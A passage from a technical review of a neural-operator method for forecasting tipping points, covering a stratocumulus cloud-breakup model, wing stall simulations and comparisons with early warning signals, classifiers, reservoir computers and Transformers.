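Part of the mechanism can be seen today between California and Hawaii, where solid cloud decks give way to scattered cumulus over warmer water. When Singer put observed conditions into a version of the model without an interactive ocean, it reproduced this transition, and changes in sea temperature alone were enough to cause it. This supports the account of decoupling but does not test the effect of CO2. Singer also warns that today's relationships between clouds and weather may not hold in a warmer climate. For example, a stronger temperature inversion, the layer of warm air that caps the deck, goes with more cloud now but may go with less under global warming.

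The evidence on the effect of CO2 comes mainly from models. The table shows the CO2 levels, in ppm, at which the cloud deck breaks up and returns. The approximate return level for the 2019 simulations comes from Salazar and Tziperman.

| Model | Break-up | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, large-eddy simulation | above 1,200 | about 300 |
| Singer, standard model | 1,300 | 400 |
| Same model, fixed water vapour in the radiation above the cloud | 2,800 | below 200 |
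| Same model, fixed sea temperature and inversion | none up to 8,000 | – |
| Salazar and Tziperman, standard model | 1,750 | 500 |
| Same model, fixed emissivity of the air above the cloud | none up to 10,000 | – |

The agreement between the first two models is not independent confirmation, because Singer tuned three parameters of the simple model to match the 2019 simulations. The tuning gave extra weight to the highest and lowest CO2 levels to preserve the model's hysteresis. Salazar and Tziperman developed their model separately, which makes it better evidence, but they also tuned several constants to the 2019 results.

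The two simple models appear to disagree about whether the sea must warm for the cloud deck to break up, because the experiments treated sea temperature differently. Singer held the sea at 290 K (17°C) at every CO2 level, and the deck never broke up. Salazar and Tziperman let the sea warm by 3°C for each doubling of CO2 and removed only the extra sea warming from lost cloud. The deck still broke up, even when they removed the water vapour feedback as well. Their result shows that the extra warming is unnecessary in their model, but not that the deck would break up over a sea that stayed cool.

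In both models, the clouds break up because cooling at the cloud top weakens, but the hysteresis arises in different ways. In Salazar and Tziperman's model, it depends on thin clouds radiating less heat than thick ones. When they fixed the cloud's emissivity, only one state remained. Singer's model has a fixed emissivity and still shows hysteresis, because the total cooling falls as the cloud cover shrinks. Hysteresis is more plausible because two different mechanisms produce it, though both are simplified versions of how a real deck loses its cooling.

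The threshold is much less certain than the mechanism. In Singer's model, a 7 per cent increase in the rate at which the sea exchanges heat and moisture with the air lowers the threshold from 1,900 to 750 ppm. Singer concludes that neither this model nor the 2019 simulations can give a robust value. Salazar and Tziperman's results are also highly sensitive to drizzle, which Singer's model leaves out, and to entrainment. They call for studies with more complex models.

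Global models have not settled the question. According to Singer, many of them do not directly represent the effect of cloud-top cooling on turbulence, so if the clouds do not break up in such a model, that would be weak evidence against a break-up. In a preliminary experiment, Singer added a cloud formula based on 𝒟 to the Community Earth System Model, a widely used global model, and quadrupled CO2 from 285 to 1,140 ppm. Low cloud cover fell by 15 to 20 per cent at six sites across the south-east Pacific, and the areas of well-coupled cloud shrank toward the coasts. The clouds did not collapse suddenly, but 1,140 ppm is below the threshold in the simple model. Singer had not yet tested higher CO2 levels or whether the clouds would return when CO2 fell.

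Earth's past offers indirect support. During the Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the Arctic was frost-free and had crocodiles. Caltech notes that existing climate models needed more than 4,000 ppm of CO2 to make the Arctic that warm, over twice the likely level at the time. The loss of stratocumulus decks could explain the additional warmth. But Salazar and Tziperman point to other cloud feedbacks that researchers have proposed for warm climates, including polar stratospheric clouds and convective clouds over the Arctic Ocean, so stratocumulus loss is not the only possible explanation.

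Schneider and colleagues think low clouds could break up in the future if CO2 keeps rising. Caltech suggested in its 2019 announcement that CO2 could pass 1,200 ppm within the next century if the world kept burning fossil fuels at the same rate. Singer describes such extreme concentrations as irrelevant to climate change in the 21st century.

Even if the tipping point is real, the clouds of a whole region would probably not vanish at once. In Singer's model, the threshold is 2,350 ppm where the sea is at 288 K (15°C) under today's CO2, but where it is at 294 K (21°C), the cloud deck has already decoupled at 400 ppm. When the model is applied to the north-east Pacific, the decks retreat toward the cold water near the coast as CO2 rises, so the region's average cloud cover declines smoothly. The forecasting test covered a single column with a single threshold, but over a real ocean this kind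 of forecast would give different dates for different places.

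## Can it forecast when a wing stalls?

The wing test is the largest of the team's tests, covering the velocity of the air at about 57,000 points, compared with five numbers in the cloud model. Its alarm also uses the least physics, checking only that air flowing past the wing neither gains nor loses volume. With this check, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues forecast both stall and an earlier change in the wake, in some cases using networks trained only at a lower Reynolds number.

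### How a wing loses lift

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord, the straight line from its front edge to its back edge. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Engineers measure lift with a coefficient:

C_L = F / (½ρU²S)

Here F is the lift force, ρ the density of the air, U its speed and S the area of the wing. Doubling the speed quadruples the force at the same C_L, so a change in the coefficient indicates a change in the flow pattern. At a large enough angle, the air separates from the upper surface and the wing stalls, meaning C_L falls rapidly with a small further increase in angle. At low Reynolds numbers, the fall tends to be more gradual and comes at around 15 degrees.

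The Reynolds number is Re = UC/ν, where U is the wing's speed through the air, C is the chord length and ν is the air's viscosity divided by its density, about 0.000015 m²/s. A wing with a 5 cm chord moving at 1.5 metres per second has a Reynolds number of 5000. Small drones routinely fly at values up to about 10,000 (Sudarsana, Singh and Sareen, 2025, *Wake Stabilization and Force Modulation via Surface Dimples on an Airfoil*). A light aircraft with a 1.5-metre chord flying at 30 metres per second has a Reynolds number of 3 million.

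At Re 5000, a wing goes through the wake transition well before it stalls. The air behind it first sheds single vortices in a regular rhythm, then sheds them in pairs. Marquet, Leontini and colleagues (2020) report in *Resolvent analysis of co-existing periodic-flow solutions around a NACA0012 airfoil* that lift rises steeply beyond an angle of attack of about 5 degrees in both experiments and two-dimensional simulations. In *Hysteresis of two-dimensional flows around a NACA0012 airfoil at Re=5000*, Marquet, Leontini and colleagues (2022) used further simulations to show that between 7 and 8 degrees the flow settles into different states depending on whether the angle is rising or falling. The wake transition therefore has the hysteresis that some definitions of a tipping point require, though it does the wing no obvious harm.

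### What the team simulated

The team simulated the two-dimensional flow around a NACA 0012 wing section, a standard symmetric shape that is 12 per cent as thick as its chord is long. The large-eddy simulation used about 200,000 cells. The wing stayed horizontal while the incoming air turned steadily, which raised the angle of attack by 0.33 degrees per time unit. One time unit is the time the air takes to travel one chord length. At this rate, going from 0 to 15 degrees takes about 45 time units.

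The team did ten runs at Re 1000, where only stall occurs, and ten at Re 5000, where the wake transition comes before stall. The runs at each Reynolds number differ only in their starting states. For the networks, the team sampled the velocities on a regular grid with a spacing of 0.01 chords. Each network predicts 0.1 time units ahead per step, so a forecast with the lead time of 1.0 takes ten steps.

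The team marked the actual time of each tipping point by hand on the curve of lift against time. This judgement matters because the whole lead time corresponds to a third of a degree. Vortex shedding also makes the lift rise and fall. In a simulation of the same wing section at Re 1000 and 10 degrees, Sudarsana and colleagues found 0.875 shedding cycles per time unit, so one cycle lasts slightly longer than the lead time. If the lift declines gradually, two careful people could easily mark the start of stall a full cycle apart.

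The ten runs at each Reynolds number also had to be split among training, calibration and testing, so at most eight were available for calibration. If each counted as a single independent sample, the smallest usable α would be about 0.69 (again with δ = 0.001). In its main transfer tests, the team used α values of 0.11 and 0.14, which rely on treating many forecasts from the same run as independent.

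### What zero divergence can detect

For a two-dimensional flow with horizontal velocity u and vertical velocity v, the law is

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

The left-hand side is the divergence. Suppose u rises from 1.00 to 1.02, in units of the incoming air speed, across a grid square with sides of length 0.01. More air then leaves horizontally than enters, so v must fall by 0.02 from the bottom of the square to the top. If the network predicts a fall of only 0.015, the divergence is (0.02 − 0.015)/0.01, or 0.5.

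The loss depends more on the shape of a forecast's error than on its size, and fine-scale, irregular errors raise it much more than broad, smooth ones. If v is correct and u is wrong by a wave with an amplitude of 0.02, the divergence peaks at 0.13 when the wave is one chord long and at 2.5 when it is 0.05 chords long.

Such a weak law can reveal a failing forecast, probably because the network predicts u and v separately and its design doesn't force them to agree. It learns how they fit together from the flows in its training data. When the air starts to separate in a way that isn't in that data, the errors in u and v no longer cancel, and the divergence rises.

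Other serious errors don't show up in the divergence. A predicted vortex can have zero divergence even if it is in the wrong place or has the wrong strength. The average of several possible flows also satisfies the law exactly, because its divergence is the average of their divergences, which are all zero. If a network couldn't determine where the next vortex would form and predicted a blurred average, its forecast could therefore be poor and still pass the check.

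This is in one respect the fairest of the team's four tests, because the check does not require the future angle of attack. The network does not receive the angle either, although it can infer the angle from the velocities.

### Familiar and unfamiliar flow

The team tested each type of network in three basic settings and three transfer tests.

| Training data | Tipping point forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
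| Re 1000, before stall | Stall at Re 1000 | RNO most accurate at every α shown |
| Re 5000, before wake transition | Wake transition at Re 5000 | RNO at least as accurate as the others |
| Re 5000, before stall | Stall at Re 5000 | RNO at least as accurate as the others |
| Re 5000, before wake transition | Stall at Re 5000 | All three mostly correct (α = 0.11) |
| Re 1000, before stall | Wake transition at Re 5000 | RNO far ahead (α = 0.14) |
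| Re 1000, before stall | Stall at Re 5000 | RNO far ahead (α = 0.11) |

In the basic settings, the MNO and the RNN often forecast the tipping points too. The RNN did so even though its predictions of the flow before stall at Re 5000 were off by 13 per cent. The alarm rule makes this possible by setting a higher threshold for a less accurate network. The basic result therefore depends more on the rule than on the choice of network.

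At Re 1000, the RNO's loss fluctuated least before stall, which made its alarm the most accurate. At Re 5000, the RNN's loss was noisy, particularly around stall. The losses of the RNO and the MNO rose slightly at the wake transition and more at stall. The rise at the wake transition appeared even when the training data included that transition, so a lack of training examples cannot be the only cause. The flow may be harder to predict while it is changing.

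That small rise complicates the first transfer test. A network trained on data from before the wake transition has no examples of either tipping point, and the alarm goes off only the first time the threshold is crossed. To forecast stall instead of the wake transition, the forecaster has to set the threshold above the first rise or start monitoring after it. Someone who had never seen either event would not know to do this, and could not tell from an alarm at the wake transition which of the two was coming.

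The transfers from Re 1000 to Re 5000 are harder because the flow has finer structure and includes a wake transition absent from the training data. The RNN gave no alarm for this transition at α = 0.11. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues conclude that the method's ability to generalise depends on how accurately the network has learned the dynamics. Accuracy on familiar flow cannot explain the RNO's advantage, though, because at Re 1000 the three networks' errors ten steps ahead are within about 3 per cent of each other. Either the RNO learned something that carries over better to the new flow, or the team happened to train a particularly good one. Networks of the same design can behave differently on unfamiliar data when training starts from different random weights, so repeating the test with several copies of each would help show which explanation is right.

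The false-positive guarantee does not cover forecasts at Re 5000 if the threshold was set from forecasts at Re 1000, because ordinary forecasts may have larger losses in the new flow. The guarantee can apply if the threshold is set from forecasts at Re 5000, but this requires pre-tipping data from that flow, so only the network transfers without new data.

The tests also don't compare the neural networks with the simple alarm many aircraft already have, which warns of stall when the angle of attack reaches a set value. Such an alarm might do well here, because the wing tilts at the same rate in every run at a given Reynolds number, though from different starting states. The team compared the networks with each other, which shows which one works best but not whether any of them is better than the alarm.

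### Faster tilting and a wing that never stalls

A gauge with a fixed setting would be less reliable when the wing tilts quickly, because the stall angle then depends on how fast it tilts. The air can stay attached beyond the usual stall angle while a large vortex forms over the wing. Lift collapses when the vortex moves away. Aerodynamicists call this dynamic stall, as opposed to the static stall of a slowly tilting wing. The team tested two faster tilt rates.

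| Degrees per time unit | Type of stall | Time units from 0 to 15 degrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Static | 45 | RNO most accurate |
| 1.32 | Static | 11 | All three networks accurate |
| 5.0 | Dynamic | 3 | All three tend to forecast stall too late |

The team trained new networks for each of the faster rates, so the results show that the method can work at different rates, but not that a network trained at one rate can work at another. The second ability would matter more in flight, because a real wing doesn't tilt at one constant rate.

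A forecast that places the stall too late can still give some warning. If it is off by 0.3 time units, the alarm comes 0.7 time units before the stall. The alarm would come after the stall only if the forecast were off by more than one time unit.

At 5 degrees per time unit, the forecasts were late only at small values of α, but in the control run without a stall, the RNO and the MNO avoided a false alarm only at the smallest α, and the RNN gave one even there. For the control run, the team raised the angle to 10 degrees at the basic rate and then lowered it to zero, which takes about 60 time units. This was presumably at Re 1000, since at Re 5000 the wing would have passed through the wake transition.

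No single α therefore worked well in both tests. A drone might fly gently for several minutes and then pitch up sharply, so it would need few false alarms during the gentle flight and a prompt alarm when it pitches up. An engineer could let α depend on how fast the wing is tilting, but would have to tune it on examples of real stalls.

### How much warning is one time unit?

At the basic rate, one time unit corresponds to a third of a degree of angle. Its length in seconds depends on the size and speed of the wing. It is 0.033 seconds for the 5 cm wing at 1.5 metres per second and 0.05 seconds for the light aircraft, both too short for a pilot to react.

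To give the pilot of the light aircraft two seconds' warning, the network would have to forecast 40 time units ahead, which is 400 steps at the present interval, compared with ten in the test. It would also have to account for what the pilot might do, because the future angle depends on the controls.

The present lead time would suit an automatic controller better. The controller would have to measure the flow, run the network for ten steps, check the result and move a control surface, all within a few hundredths of a second. The wing would also need time to respond.

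### What a real wing would add

The simulated stall at Re 5000 may not closely match what a real wing does. Sudarsana and colleagues cite experiments in which the flow over the same wing section at Re 5300 separated abruptly as the angle of attack rose, but without the sudden loss of lift seen in a usual stall. That loss appeared only at Reynolds numbers of about 10,000 and above.

Real flow also varies along the span of a wing. At 14 degrees, close to the stall angle, the flow over a NACA 0012 section becomes three-dimensional between Re 750 and 1000, according to *Biglobal resolvent analysis of separated flow over a NACA0012 airfoil* (2025), so even the team's slower flow is at or beyond the limit of a two-dimensional description. The simulated slice is only three grid cells, or 0.002 chords, wide. Experiments on stalled wings have found patterns called stall cells, which *Bifurcation scenario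 for trailing-edge stall airfoil* (2021) describes as typically about one chord across, about 500 times the width of the slice.

A three-dimensional test would take much more computation. Sudarsana and colleagues used 26.8 million cells for their three-dimensional simulations, over 130 times as many as the Caltech-led team used. The network would also grow. The RNO keeps 26 modes in each of two spatial dimensions, and keeping 26 in a third would multiply the number of weights in each Fourier layer by 26.

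In three dimensions, the physical law would also need data on how the sideways velocity changes along the span. Air can leave a two-dimensional slice sideways, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of u and v alone could appear to violate the law. Above roughly a third of the speed of sound, air also compresses noticeably, so engineers would have to replace zero divergence with a law that includes density.

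At the Reynolds numbers of full-size aircraft, stall looks more like the tipping point in the one-variable equation. In *Post-stall hysteresis and flow field unsteadiness on an NACA 0012 airfoil*, Hristov and Ansell (2017) measured a hysteresis loop at Re 1 million, in which the flow at a given angle depended on whether the angle was rising or falling. *Bifurcation scenario for the low-frequency oscillations of the turbulent flow* reports simulations of another wing section at Re 1.8 million, in which high-lift and low-lift solutions exist at the same angle, connected by an intermediate solution. A warning would be more valuable in such a flow, because reducing the angle slightly after stall might not restore the lift. But the flow also has much finer detail. Going from Re 5000 to 5 million, a factor of 1,000, makes the smallest eddies in fully developed turbulence about 180 times smaller,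 because their size scales roughly as Re^(−3/4). The team's successful transfer covers a factor of five in Reynolds number.

An aircraft also cannot measure the velocity of the air at 57,000 points. It could carry pressure sensors on its wings, and another network could estimate the surrounding flow from their readings. *Sparse surface pressure-based reconstruction of the flow around a thick airfoil* (2025) uses a small number of such sensors to reconstruct the velocity in the direction of the stream, but the RNO would also need the other velocity component. The reconstruction would have to stay accurate as the wing approached stall, or its errors could set off the alarm.

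Sze Chai Leung and Jane Bae, who helped write the tipping-point paper, have also worked on where to put such sensors. *Smart Sensor Placement* (Leung, Zhou and Bae, 2025) describes a method that groups locations with similar readings, keeps one from each group, and ranks those by how much they help a network predict a quantity such as lift. This avoids using two sensors to collect nearly the same information. Bae and her coauthors see a use for flow sensing in automatic control, particularly in protecting small aircraft and drones from gusts. They say a controller's performance in that task depends largely on how accurately it senses the flow.

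Gusts would be a harder test than any of the team's runs. If a drone flying at 10 metres per second meets an upward gust of 2 metres per second, its angle of attack rises by about 11 degrees almost at once. In the team's runs, the angle rose steadily, and the networks could use that trend to predict a stall, but the flow around a wing may contain no sign of a gust before it arrives.

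## How does it compare with other ways of forecasting tipping points?

The Caltech-led team compared the RNO's tipping forecasts only with those of two other networks, using the same alarm rule for all three. Other researchers use quite different methods. The oldest, early warning signals, requires only a record of how the system fluctuates, without a neural network or a physical law.

### Critical slowing down

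Early warning signals rely on critical slowing down, in which a system drifting toward a bifurcation recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. In the one-variable equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, a small disturbance from the lower stable state decays at the rate 3x² − 1. This rate falls from 2 at r = 0 to 0.19 at r = 0.38 and reaches zero at the fold.

Researchers cannot nudge an ocean and time its recovery, but weather disturbs it constantly. Suppose random kicks with variance σ² hit a system at regular intervals, and x(n) is its distance from the stable state just after kick n. If the kicks are small,

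x(n+1) = a·x(n) + noise

Here *a* is the fraction of the distance that remains when the next kick arrives, which equals e^(−recovery rate × interval). It also equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting this equation to data as the simplest and most common way to estimate stability.

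Each new kick is independent of x(n), so the variances add. If V is the long-run variance of x, then V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − a²)

The variance is 1.3σ² for a = 0.5, 5.3σ² for a = 0.9, and about 50σ² for a = 0.99. It grows as a approaches 1 because each kick has barely faded when the next arrives, so the kicks pile up.

The table applies this to the one-variable equation, with a kick every half time unit.

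| r | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation a | Variance V/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.26 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1.74 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 5.76 |

Both signals rise as r approaches the fold at 0.385, but the variance rises mostly near the end. It grows by two-thirds between r = −0.5 and r = 0.3, then more than triples by r = 0.38.

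To predict when a system will tip from a rising trend in autocorrelation, a forecaster has to convert the autocorrelation into a recovery rate and extrapolate that rate to zero. The result depends on the kind of bifurcation ahead. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in roughly a straight line. Lohmann (2026) points out in *Predicting tipping points* that near a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state loses its stability to an oscillation, the recovery rate itself falls in roughly a straight line. Extrapolating from the values at r = 0.2 and 0.3 with the fold rule gives a threshold of 0.37, close to the true 0.385, while the Hopf rule gives 0.49.

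This matters because some simple models of the Atlantic overturning circulation tip through a Hopf bifurcation. According to Lohmann, recent studies that found early warning signals in records of the Atlantic circulation, the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon all assumed a fold bifurcation.

### When the signals work and when they fail

Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions for critical slowing down to give a useful warning:

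1. The system passes slowly through a bifurcation at which a stable resting state loses its stability.
2. The noise is simple and weak.
3. The data are good enough, and frequent enough, to estimate the recovery rate.
4. The system is already close enough to the bifurcation for a simplified equation to describe it, and the forcing changes slowly and in a consistent direction.

They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets these conditions.

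Noise-induced tipping breaks the first condition. If r stays at 0.3 until a run of random kicks pushes the system past the threshold, the recovery rate stays at 0.86 and neither signal has a trend. Rate-induced tipping can break it too. In the example dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, the recovery rate is 2√μ for any fixed λ, so the stable state does not become less stable as λ rises. The system tips only because λ rises too fast for it to follow the stable state as it moves.

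Lohmann expects slowing down before a chaotic system tips as well, but oscillations within the chaos can interfere with the usual statistics, so researchers first have to find a suitable quantity to measure. The signals can also appear before changes that are not catastrophic, or when a system is merely very sensitive to its conditions.

Even when slowing down correctly warns that a system's present state is losing stability, it does not show which state will replace it. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, have produced four alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or only the southern part survives.

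### The team's test on the cloud model

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues tested early warning signals on the cloud model. They smoothed the record of each of its five variables and calculated the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in moving windows a quarter as long as the record. They measured the trends in both with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of times in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A τ of 1 means a steady rise and −1 a steady fall.

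The variance of the cloud fraction rose strongly, with a τ of 0.89, meaning that the later value was higher in about 94 per cent of pairs of values. In the other two variables shown, the variance fell, with τ at −0.83 and −0.69. Autocorrelation fell in all three, with τ at −0.48, −0.59 and −0.33. Someone watching only the variance of the cloud fraction would have seen a clear warning, but either of the other variables would have led them to conclude that the system was becoming more stable.

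The result supports the team's conclusion that these signals are unreliable as general indicators of tipping, but it is weaker evidence that the cloud deck does not slow down. The random disturbances in this model come only from CO2, and their size in parts per million stays the same throughout. But the warming effect of CO2 depends on its logarithm, so an extra 1 ppm has less than a third as much effect at 1,300 ppm as at 400. If nothing else changed, this would reduce the variance by a factor of about ten. The disturbances therefore have less effect as the tipping point approaches, which could hide the slowing down in some variables, though a forecaster who knew this could correct for it.

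The test also does not compare the signals with the RNO. The team set no alarm threshold for the signals, so they have no false-positive rate or predicted date to compare with the RNO's. The team describes the signals as unreliable in "the systems we study" but reports testing them only on the clouds. The Lorenz-63 and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky runs would suit the signals even less, because those systems move periodically before tipping and receive no random kicks.

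### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

A neural network can use more than two statistics. In the most direct version, researchers simulate many runs, label each by whether and how it tips, and train a network to predict the label from the part of the run before any tipping.

In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a network on a large library of simulated transitions to recognise which type of bifurcation was coming. They reasoned that very different systems behave alike near the same type of bifurcation, so the network might recognise one in a system it has never seen. It outperformed variance and autocorrelation in tests on 268 time series from models and real systems. The method is limited to the types of bifurcation in its library.

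In *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (2024), Huang, Bathiany and colleagues studied a case where the traditional signals fail. They simulated three simple systems under fast-changing conditions, giving every run of a system the same forcing but different noise. In the first system, about 37 per cent of 300,000 runs tipped. They compared 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not, cutting them off at matching times. Autocorrelation was indistinguishable between the two groups, and variance rose in both.

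Their network distinguished runs that would tip from runs that would not, with about 60 per cent accuracy 100 time steps before tipping and 95 per cent accuracy 10 steps before. Half of the runs tipped, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the earlier forecasts were only slightly better than chance.

Huang and colleagues also report that the network's output differed significantly between the groups up to 290 steps ahead, and up to 1,000 steps in another system. With 60,000 runs in each group, however, a gap of less than one percentage point between the two distributions is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The result shows that some information exists that early, but not that anyone could use it to forecast a single run.

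Another limitation is that they trained a separate network for each lead time, whereas a real forecaster does not know how much time is left. In *Probabilistic anticipation of AMOC transitions under critical forcing magnitudes and rates*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement with a network that updates the probability of tipping as a run unfolds. They applied it to a simple model of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which they calibrated to a full climate model.

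In this model, fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic can shut the circulation down. Without noise, the circulation collapses when the inflow rises slowly past 0.53 sverdrups (Sv), where 1 Sv is a million cubic metres per second. It also collapses if the inflow reaches just 0.41 Sv within 200 years, which is rate-induced tipping. With noise, the average threshold for a slow rise drops to 0.43 Sv, and a rise to 0.39 Sv over 200 years tips some runs but not others. The amount of inflow, the speed of its rise and noise therefore act together to cause tipping, and no single threshold separates safe conditions from unsafe ones.

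Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the network on 100,000 runs, half of which collapsed. They compared it with variance and autocorrelation using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run that tips gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run that does not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC of 1. They conclude that their network gives effective warnings where the traditional signals are unreliable.

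Two choices probably made the network's task easier. The researchers subtracted the average of the runs that did not collapse from every run, but the real Atlantic provides only one run, so a forecaster would have to take that average from a model. They also dated each collapse to when the circulation fell below zero and stayed there. By then the circulation has lost all its strength, so the network's last inputs before that moment probably show the collapse under way.

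Classifiers have a clear advantage over the Caltech-led method when the outcome depends on chance, because they can estimate the probability of tipping, while the method's physics-loss alarm gives no such estimate. The main weakness of classifiers is that they need many examples of tipping. Nobody has such examples for the real Atlantic, so classifiers have to learn from simulations, and their reliability depends on how closely those simulations resemble it.

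### Reservoir computers

Other researchers train a network to imitate the system itself and then let it run ahead, as the Caltech-led team does. Most of them use reservoir computers, whose internal state h changes at each step according to a rule such as

h′ = (1 − q)h + q tanh(Ah + Bu + c)

Here u is the input, and q controls how quickly the state changes. The matrices A and B are random and stay fixed. The output is a weighted sum of the entries of h, and training adjusts only those weights, using a single linear regression instead of many rounds of gradual adjustment.

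In *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse* (2020), Kong, Fan and colleagues gave their network the control parameter as an extra input. They trained it on data from three values of the parameter, all on the safe side of the tipping point. They then fed in other values and checked whether the network's own predictions collapsed.

| System | Training values | True critical value | Predicted critical value |
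|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulse in an optical cavity (Ikeda map) | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Three-species food chain | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 0.9997 ± 0.0004 |

These predictions are averages over 1,000 networks for the laser and 500 for the food chain. Kong and colleagues warn that a single network's prediction can be far off, and that errors grow as the training values get further from the critical value. In both systems, the critical value was about half the width of the training range beyond the last training value, so the extrapolation was modest.

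The network also predicted how long the food chain would last beyond the critical value, where the populations fluctuate chaotically for a while before the predator dies out. It predicted an average of about 1,350 time units, against a true value of 1,330.

*Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024) uses dynamical systems theory to explain why networks with this extra input can predict such transitions. The input is also the method's main practical requirement. A forecaster needs to know which parameter is driving the change, measure it at several values, and project when it will reach its critical value. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues object that many outside influences may act on a real system at once and may be hard to identify or measure.

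In *Unsupervised learning for anticipating critical transitions* (2026), Shirin Panahi and colleagues estimate a system's hidden driver from its behaviour. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. A reservoir computer then uses the estimate in place of a measured parameter.

Patel and Ott had already developed a network in 2022 that did not need the parameter as an input. It received only the system's past states and a signal that increased linearly with time, which indicated that conditions were changing but not how. For some systems, it predicted both the tipping and the behaviour afterwards.

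The method can be sensitive to how the network's settings are chosen. When Patel and Ott chose them only for accurate short-term forecasts, as is common, the network missed the Lorenz-63 transition and kept predicting periodic motion. It succeeded when they also checked whether long forecasts had realistic statistics. The RNO may have the same problem, since a low error over a few steps does not guarantee good forecasts over many.

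Patel and Ott also combined their network with an imperfect physical model. They tested this on the Lorenz-63 transition with hysteresis, where the network's own forecasts had failed, using a Lorenz model in which σ and β were twice their true values. The model was useless by itself, but the combination predicted tipping in more than 99 per cent of 2,000 runs and realistically reproduced the chaos that followed, although the predicted timing was often wrong. The Caltech-led method, by contrast, uses physical laws only to check the forecast.

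### Large systems in space

Critics often object that reservoir computers do not scale to large systems, because each input is a fixed list of numbers and a detailed map of the ocean contains a great many numbers. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues raise this objection against several of the methods above.

In *Anticipating tipping in spatiotemporal systems with machine learning*, Deb, Zhai and colleagues (2026) address this problem by first compressing the data with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every map as a sum of a few fixed patterns with changing weights. With 10,000 grid points, 1,000 dates and five patterns, for example, this replaces 10 million numbers with 55,000, and the reservoir computer has to predict only five weights at each step. They report predicting the tipping time to within a narrow window in several spatial systems and in projections from CMIP5, an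 international set of climate model runs.

This only partly answers the objection. The patterns are tied to one grid, whereas a neural operator can in principle work on different grids. A few fixed patterns may also poorly describe a flow whose structures move and change shape, such as the vortices behind a wing. If the patterns come only from pre-tipping data, they may be unable to represent a new arrangement that appears after tipping. The climate results are an important step beyond toy equations, but the projections are still simulations.

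### Transformers, pretrained forecasters and surrogates

Large language models use the Transformer architecture, which weighs many earlier inputs at once instead of keeping a running memory. Researchers have also trained large Transformers on many kinds of data, hoping the models can forecast new systems without further training.

*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) tested Transformers and reservoir computers on the same task, using the food chain, an electrical power system, the Ikeda map and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. As in the earlier work by Kong and colleagues, the researchers trained the networks on three safe parameter values and then gave them one beyond the critical point. They repeated each experiment 50 times.

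The Transformers made accurate forecasts at the training values but never predicted a collapse. They kept producing the fluctuations they had learned, even after the researchers widened the training range and changed the size of the network. The reservoir computers predicted collapse with roughly a thousandth as many trainable parameters. They also needed only 1,000 to 10,000 data points, compared with about a million for the Transformers.

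Zhai and colleagues suggest that reservoir computers do better because they are dynamical systems themselves, while the Transformer's central operation is less sensitive to the order of events. They did not test this explanation separately. The RNO also carries a state forward in time, which might help it in the same way, but nobody has tried it on these collapses.

General-purpose pretrained forecasters don't look promising either. Zhai and colleagues cite a study in which large pretrained models such as Chronos did worse than "parroting", which copies an earlier stretch of the series. Parroting can't forecast a collapse that hasn't happened before, so a model that can't beat it on ordinary data is a doubtful choice for tipping points.

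A Transformer may do better when its training data include tipping. *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics* (2026) uses a modified Transformer as a fast substitute for a simulation and trains it on labelled runs from simplified climate models. The training loss allows some error in timing as long as the predicted curve has the right shape and size. This makes sense when noise makes the exact date unpredictable, but it also means the network is trained less strictly to get the date right.

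### What the Caltech-led method takes from Patel and Ott

The Caltech-led alarm builds on an observation from earlier work, including Patel and Ott's, that the error of a network trained on data from before a tipping point jumps when the system reaches that point. In Patel and Ott's Lorenz-63 test, the error fell again once the late forecasts also became chaotic.

Patel and Ott used this error to judge their forecasts, not to raise an alarm. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues call it a hindsight indicator because it can't be calculated until the actual outcome is known. Their physics loss can be calculated before then, and they add a threshold with a stated false-positive rate, which the earlier work lacked.

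The two measures do not always agree. For example, a network whose forecast tips a little late could have a large prediction error but a low physics loss.

### The paper's comparison table

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues summarise competing methods in a table of ticks and crosses, four columns of which are shown here. "General" means that a method applies to any type of tipping point, and "function space" means that it works on whole fields at any resolution.

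| Method | General | Function space | Fast | Needs only pre-tipping data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical solver | Yes | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Early warning signals | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bury and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Patel and Ott | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Caltech-led method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for Patel and Ott in the last column is misleading. They trained their network only on data from before the tipping point, as the Caltech-led team did. The team's reason for the "no" is that the error signal requires post-tipping data for comparison. But Patel and Ott's forecast does not depend on that signal, because the network's predictions switch from periodic to chaotic motion. Their Ikeda map test comes closest to an exception, because noise had occasionally pushed the system into the post-tipping region during training. Without those excursions,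 the network could not reliably predict what happened after the tipping point.

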